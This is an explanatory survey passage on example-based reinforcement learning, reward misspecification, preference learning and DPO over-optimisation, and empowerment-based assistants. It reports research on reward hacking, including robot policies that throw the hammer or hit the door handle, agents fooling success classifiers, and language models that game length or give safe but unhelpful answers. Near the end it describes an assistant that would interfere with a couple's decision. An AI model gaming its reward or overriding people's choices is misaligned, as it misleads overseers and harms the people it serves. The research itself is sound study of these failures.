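On a real Panda arm, VPACE learned to open a drawer in about 100 minutes and a door in about 200. SQIL alone learned neither. The team collected 50 examples per task, all in under a minute, by moving the robot into position by hand. These were fairly simple versions of the tasks, because the arm could move only along a line for the drawer and in a plane for the door, and a printed marker gave it the position of each. VPACE also requires more work from the user than RCE does, because the user has to choose the practice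 tasks and supply examples of them.

### Learning from recorded attempts

RCE and VPACE learn by trial and error, which is slow and sometimes dangerous on a real machine. Hatch and colleagues, including Eysenbach and Levine, designed Learning to Achieve Examples Offline (LAEO) for agents that have only a fixed set of recorded attempts.

LAEO replaces RCE's recursion with a contrastive model, f, which takes a state, an action and a candidate future state. For positive examples, the candidate comes from later in the same attempt; for negative ones, it comes from anywhere in the data. A perfectly trained model satisfies

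$$e^{f(s,a,s_f)} = \frac{p(s_f \text{ in the future} \mid s,a)}{p(s_f)}$$

The numerator uses the same discounted weighting of future moments as before. If states with the nail in are five times as common after a firm grip as in the data overall, the ratio is 5. LAEO averages this ratio over the success examples to estimate the Q-value, up to a constant:

$$Q(s,a) = \frac{c}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s^*}\left[e^{f(s,a,s^*)}\right]$$

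It then trains a policy to choose high-value actions while staying close to the recorded ones.

This approach needs fewer examples. A reward classifier has to learn what success looks like from the few examples the person supplied, whereas LAEO fits its model to the much larger record of attempts. On a task of pushing a block using camera images, LAEO did as well with 1 success example as with 200. ORIL, the strongest competitor, did worse with fewer examples. When Hatch and colleagues increased the record from about 31,000 attempts to 300,000, LAEO kept improving, while ORIL levelled off.

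In another version of the pushing task, the gripper hid the block from the camera whenever it reached down to push. LAEO succeeded in 51.9% of attempts and ORIL in 33.9%. Across the six main tasks, LAEO matched or beat the methods that learn a reward, with the clearest gains on pushing and opening a window. Hatch and colleagues did not compare LAEO with RCE or SQIL, because nobody had yet adapted those methods to recorded data.

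LAEO also restores some of the reusability lost in RCE. The team trained a model only on data from closing a drawer, then gave it single examples of six different outcomes, such as a half-closed drawer or a gripper far from the handle. By searching for actions that the model rated highly, the robot had some success on all six, while random actions never succeeded. The model represents what tends to follow an action, so a user can change the goal without retraining the model.

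### A single goal, and a return to explicit rewards

Contrastive learning can also make practice tasks unnecessary in some cases. *A Single Goal is All You Need* (2024) reports a bin-picking test of Eysenbach's single-goal method in which the agent received only one observation of a block in the left bin. The agent learned to move its hand, then push the block, then pick it up, before it had ever put the block in the bin. VPACE's designers had to specify such steps manually. The researchers have no clear theoretical explanation for why the single-goal method explores so well.

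Other recent robotics work has gone back to training explicit rewards. In *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL*, Tsao, Wagenmaker and Levine (2026) train a discriminator much like AIRL's to distinguish the agent's successful attempts from its failed ones, using the successful attempts in place of expert demonstrations. Unlike VICE's classifier, which learns whether a state solves the task, this discriminator learns whether a step resembles those in successful attempts, so it can reward progress long before the end. The agent receives this reward in addition to the ordinary reward for success, and Tsao and colleagues prove that the addition does not change which policies are best in deterministic environments. In simulation, a large pretrained robot model reached 90% success in roughly half as many steps as it needed with the success reward alone.

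*Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is closer to RCE. Its model, eVTA₀, learns to estimate the probability of eventual success from its own prediction one step later. But it takes only the task description and recent images, not a proposed action, so it cannot choose between actions as RCE's classifier does. Wu and colleagues subtract 1 from the probability and use the result as the reward in a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. On a set of long simulated tasks, training with this reward raised a pretrained robot's success rate by 10.8 percentage points, while training on success or failure alone lowered it by 1.4.

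An explicit reward suits this work because it works with the algorithms engineers already use to improve large pretrained policies. But a person or an automatic check has to label each attempt as a success or a failure, whereas RCE's user supplies a set of solved states once, before training.

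## Misspecified examples, and what human feedback adds

A user can supply only correct success examples and still give the agent the wrong goal. The examples show which states solve the task, but not how often the user tried each solution. A solution may be common in the examples because it works well, or only because the user tried it more often.

### Two shelves

Eysenbach and colleagues illustrate the problem with tidying. A person usually puts things away on a shelf at eye level, while a robot more often handles the one near the floor. For any state s, Bayes' rule gives

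$$p(e_t=1 \mid s) = \frac{p_U(s \mid e_t=1)}{p_U(s)}\; p_U(e_t=1)$$

The numerator is the state's share of the success examples. The denominator is the user's state distribution, or how often the user visited the state whether or not the task was solved there. This distribution is unknown, so RCE substitutes the state's share of the replay buffer. In effect, this assumes that the user can do what the robot can do and does it as often.

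Suppose the two shelves are equally good. The user supplies 80 examples of the high shelf and 20 of the low one, simply because they used the shelves in that proportion. The robot's own experience is 20% high shelf and 80% low shelf.

| | High shelf | Low shelf |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the success examples | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Share of the user's visits (unknown to the robot) | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Share of the robot's visits | 0.2 | 0.8 |
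| Correct relative rating | 1 | 1 |
| RCE's relative rating | 4 | 0.25 |

RCE therefore rates the high shelf 16 times better. With γ = 0.99, the robot would accept a delay of up to 275 steps to use it, which is longer than a whole attempt at any of the 2021 tasks. It would also choose the high shelf even if it succeeded there only one time in ten and always succeeded with the low one.

Other methods, such as VICE, need the same assumption to solve example-based control, though VICE's designers did not state it. Eysenbach and colleagues report that RCE works in practice in some cases that violate the assumption.

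### Planning for the worst case

They also propose a remedy, *robust example-based control*, in which the agent prepares for the least favourable user's state distribution. Write q(s) for a state's share of the success examples and ρ(s) for the share of discounted future time that the policy spends there. The agent then solves

$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{p_U}\; p(e_t=1)\sum_s \rho(s)\,\frac{q(s)}{p_U(s)}$$

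The minimum is what an imaginary opponent would choose. If the robot favours the high shelf, the opponent supposes that the user tried that shelf very often, which makes its 80 successes less impressive. The opponent's best choice makes $p_U(s)$ proportional to $\sqrt{\rho(s)\,q(s)}$. Substituting this leaves the agent with a score of

$$p(e_t=1)\left(\sum_s\sqrt{\rho(s)\,q(s)}\right)^2 = p(e_t=1)\left(1-\tfrac{1}{2}H^2\right)^2, \qquad H^2=\sum_s\left(\sqrt{\rho(s)}-\sqrt{q(s)}\right)^2$$

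H² is the squared Hellinger distance, which measures how much two distributions differ. It is zero when they are identical, so the best policy matches the examples as closely as it can.

If we leave out the constant $p(e_t=1)$ and count only time spent at the two shelves, a robot that always uses the low shelf scores 0.2 and one that always uses the high shelf scores 0.8. Splitting time evenly scores 0.9, and using the high shelf 80% of the time and the low shelf 20% scores the maximum of 1.

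The robot's goal is now to match the mix of examples. This helps if some examples are wrong, because a robot that uses both shelves will still succeed part of the time if the user later rejects one shelf. But the user's 80/20 split came from habit, and the robot has to use the high shelf four times as often as the low one, even if the low one is easier to reach and just as good.

RCE does not solve this worst-case problem directly, but Eysenbach and colleagues argue that it may approach the solution because it keeps collecting data. As the robot uses the high shelf more, data from that shelf makes up more of the replay buffer and the shelf's rating falls. The two shelves' ratings are equal when the buffer is 80% high shelf and 20% low shelf. At 95% high shelf, the relative ratings would be about 0.84 for the high shelf and 4 for the low one, and the robot would switch to the low shelf.

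In a small navigation test with two groups of success states, an agent trained on a fixed, uniform set of transitions went straight to the nearer group. An agent that periodically collected new data ended up visiting both.

The proof shows that a worst-case solution is a fixed point of this repeated process, meaning that an agent that has reached it can stay there. It assumes that some policy can match the distribution of examples exactly, which would require the agent to spend every step in a solved state. It also doesn't show that training reaches the fixed point. Eysenbach and colleagues call the result "quite weak".

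### When correct examples define the wrong reward

Reward misspecification is a gap between an agent's objective and what its designers want. Success examples can create such a gap because they implicitly define a reward function. Hatch and colleagues give a formula for the simplest version of this reward, which covers a finite list of states. If every state appears equally often in the recorded data, a state's reward under the formula is the number of times it appears among the examples. The user who supplied the shelf examples would then have given the high shelf 80 points and the low shelf 20 without meaning to score either.

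Using examples of success removes one common source of trouble because there are no points for partial progress, such as the bonus for lifting the hammer in the hammer task's reward function.

Examples can still leave out something important. The researchers made the table-clearing examples by deleting the object, so success meant an image without it. They also scored the agent by whether the object was out of sight. By either standard, sweeping a glass onto the floor is as good as putting it away. A gripper that hides a small object from the camera could also produce an image much like a success example.

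A second gap arises because RCE's objective depends only on states. Suppose the robot knocks over a cup on its way to the shelf. If the observations include the cup, and it is upright in every example, the agent may learn to leave it upright. Otherwise, the agent can't tell that the cup fell. Harm that leaves no trace in the final state counts against the agent only by delaying success, because the implicit reward is never negative and an unsuccessful state earns zero whether it is harmless or dangerous.

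Ablett and colleagues saw what this can lead to on the robot-hand tasks, where their trained policies opened the door by hitting the handle without grasping it and drove the nail by throwing the hammer. The policies earned high scores, but Ablett and colleagues expect that such movements would almost certainly damage real equipment. They saw this behaviour in their own method, VPACE, and in several others, and do not single out RCE. The tasks' standard reward functions also gave these policies high scores, so the fault is not limited to examples. They dealt with it by keeping the same examples and changing how the hand moves, replacing absolute target positions with small changes of position.

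The 2021 experiment with negative examples did not test whether examples of failure can rule out such behaviour. Its negative examples were all states from the start of an attempt, so they showed an unsolved task, not a broken door or any other outcome to avoid.

### Asking the user during training

Two years before RCE, Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, looked for a way to stop an agent from fooling its success classifier. At fixed intervals during training, their robot picks the state since its last query that the classifier rates most likely to be a success, shows the user the image, and asks whether it is one. They also tried querying the states where the classifier was least certain, a common strategy, but it worked poorly. The agent seeks out states with high ratings, so the damaging errors are failures that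 the classifier confidently labels as successes.

They tested the idea on a real robot arm with only camera images as input. For each task, the user supplied 80 success examples and then answered 25 questions for pushing a mug onto a coaster, 50 for draping a cloth over a box and 75 for putting a book on a shelf. Training took between 90 minutes and about four hours. The table gives success rates over 10 trials.

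| Method | Mug | Cloth | Book |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed classifier | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Classifier with questions | 60% | 100% | 0% |
| VICE | 0% | 100% | 60% |
| VICE with questions | 100% | 100% | 100% |

In the combined method, a "no" from the user changes nothing, because VICE already treats every state the robot visits as a negative example. The user's "yes" answers add new examples of success from the robot's own attempts, which also makes the examples more like the states the robot can reach.

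RCE has some of VICE's protection, since its loss lowers the classifier's output on every stored transition, including those that only look successful. But users have no way to correct it. Eysenbach and colleagues tried supplying a new set of success examples every 100,000 training iterations, and performance did not change. They drew the new sets the same way as the original, however, so the new examples were not corrections.

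Questions about images are also limited by what the images show. A user who sees only a picture of an empty table cannot tell whether the glass is in the cupboard or on the floor.

### Choosing between behaviours

In preference learning, the user compares two behaviours, which can be entire attempts. Someone who watches one robot hand swing the hammer and another throw it can choose the swing, even though both drive the nail in. The user can also make new comparisons during training, when the agent finds tricks that nobody foresaw.

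A standard way to turn the choices into rewards is the Bradley–Terry model, which relates the probability of preferring behaviour 1 to the difference between the two rewards:

$$p(1 \succ 2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)}}$$

Equal rewards give a probability of one half, and a difference of 2 gives about 0.88. The method fits a reward model to the user's choices, then trains the agent to maximise the model's output.

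Eysenbach and colleagues did not compare RCE with preference learning, so there is no direct test of which specifies goals better. But RCE's user is finished before training begins, while preference learning requires people to compare attempts during training. Singh and colleagues say these comparisons are often hard to make early on, when every attempt may be equally bad. They also cite an earlier preference-learning experiment that needed about 1,000 answers from people and tens of millions of simulated steps, whereas their own method needed 25 to 75 answers and tens of thousands of steps or fewer.

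Comparisons also record what people choose, which can differ from what is good for them. A behaviour that only looks good can win the comparison, and an agent trained on the result learns to look good. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when an agent optimises an imperfect reward model too hard, which researchers call over-optimisation. They used a fixed "gold standard" model in place of people and trained a second reward model on its judgements. Optimising the second model too hard could lower the score from the first.

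### Dropping the reward model from preference learning

Like example-based control, preference learning has a version without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. It starts from the usual objective, which is to earn a high reward without moving too far from a reference model. The best policy π for that objective has a known form, and rearranging it expresses the reward in terms of the policy:

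$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \text{a term that depends only on the prompt } x$$

Here y is an answer, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, and β sets how strongly the objective discourages moving away from it. The last term cancels when the Bradley–Terry model compares two answers to the same prompt. DPO can therefore train the language model directly with a classification loss instead of reinforcement learning, making preferred answers more likely relative to rejected ones.

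DPO closely parallels RCE. Both replace a two-stage process with a single classification problem, and both allow an implicit reward to be recovered afterwards, from the policy in DPO and from the success classifier in RCE. If dropping the reward model were enough to prevent over-optimisation, DPO should be free of it.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues trained language models of three sizes, from 1 to 6.9 billion parameters, to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, with seven settings of β, which controls how far a model can move from the reference model. They measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred a model's summary to a human-written one. As they let the models move further from the reference model, quality usually rose and then fell. Some models with more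 freedom did best after only a quarter of the training data and then got worse. The exception was IPO at the largest size, which showed little or no decline.

They attribute this to the comparisons leaving too much undetermined. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C. One person prefers A to B, another prefers B to A, and nobody rates C. DPO's loss is lowest whenever A and B are equally likely, which is true of a model that gives each of them half the time, but also of one that always answers C. Success examples have a similar weakness, because they don't determine how a neural network will rate states unlike any it has seen.

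An answer can look good because it is long. Rafailov and colleagues cite earlier evidence that answers from models trained with DPO kept getting longer after their quality had stopped improving. In their own tests, penalising length did not fix the over-optimisation.

Later papers treat the problem as unsolved. *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (2025) reports that researchers first thought direct methods were immune to reward hacking, until work on answer length showed otherwise. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) proposes varying β between pairs, and *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) proposes a different fix. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes DPO models that drift from what people want by settling on a narrow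 set of safe but unhelpful answers.

This evidence applies to RCE only by analogy, because the experiments used language models and fixed sets of comparisons, while RCE learns from success examples and its own trial and error. The experiments show that removing a separate reward model does not by itself prevent over-optimisation, but they cannot show how often it happens in RCE. Ablett and colleagues found that another example-based method overrated some states, which is closer evidence, though that method lacked RCE's limit on labels.

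### Helping without inferring a goal

Examples and comparisons both require the person to convey a goal. Eysenbach later worked with Vivek Myers and others on ways to help people without knowing what they want. This work builds on *AvE* (2020), which trained assistants to increase a person's *empowerment*, meaning their ability to affect the world through their actions.

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) measures empowerment by how much the person's current action $a^H$ reveals about a future state $s^+$:

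$$I(a^H; s^+ \mid s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{p(s^+\mid s,a^H)}{p(s^+\mid s)}\right]$$

Suppose a person at a junction is equally likely to turn left or right. If boxes block both paths, the person stays put whichever way they try to go, so the ratio is 1 and empowerment is 0. If a robot clears both paths, each choice leads to a different place and raises the probability of ending up there from 1/2 to 1, so the ratio is 2 and empowerment is log 2, about 0.69.

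The method, called ESR, estimates this quantity with the same kind of contrastive learning as LAEO. One model predicts future states from the person's action, and another predicts them without it. The difference between their scores is the robot's reward. The robot still maximises a reward, but computing it doesn't require guessing the person's aims.

The researchers proved that, over a long enough horizon, high empowerment guarantees the person a minimum average reward. The proof assumes that the person's possible goals are spread evenly over all states and that every state is reachable. Because the reward is averaged over those goals, the guarantee may not hold for the one goal a particular person has.

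They tested ESR in Overcooked, a game in which two players prepare dishes together. The simulated partner was a policy trained to imitate recorded play. In a cramped kitchen, ESR scored about 91, compared with 69 for an assistant that acted at random, 39 for one that inferred the partner's reward and 5 for AvE. ESR also scored highest in the other two kitchens, by smaller margins. The experiments involved no live human players, and ESR requires observing the person's actions, which may be difficult outside a simulation.

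In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to coding assistants and tested it with people. They reasoned that a programmer typing predictable boilerplate has little influence over the result, so the assistant should write that part and stop when a real decision comes up. Their method, Empower, takes programs that people wrote, cuts each one at a random point and trains the assistant on the longest continuation to which another language model assigns a high enough probability. If the next three tokens, or pieces of text, have probabilities of 0.95, 0.9 and 0.3, the running product is 0.95, 0.86 and 0.26. With a cut-off of 0.5, the assistant would learn to suggest the first two tokens and leave the third to the programmer.

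In a study with 18 participants, 78% preferred the Empower assistant to a strong alternative. Participants accepted its suggestions 31% more often and deleted 26% less of the text they had accepted. In tests with a language model simulating the programmer, Empower raised the success rate on difficult coding problems by an average of 192% over an assistant with ordinary fine-tuning. It needed no ratings or comparisons from users, but its training signal is predictability, and a common mistake can be as predictable as correct code.

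Empowerment can also conflict with what a person wants. The 2024 paper gives the example of a couple who decide to have a child, which will leave them with fewer choices of where to go on holiday. An assistant that maximised their options would have a reason to interfere with their decision.
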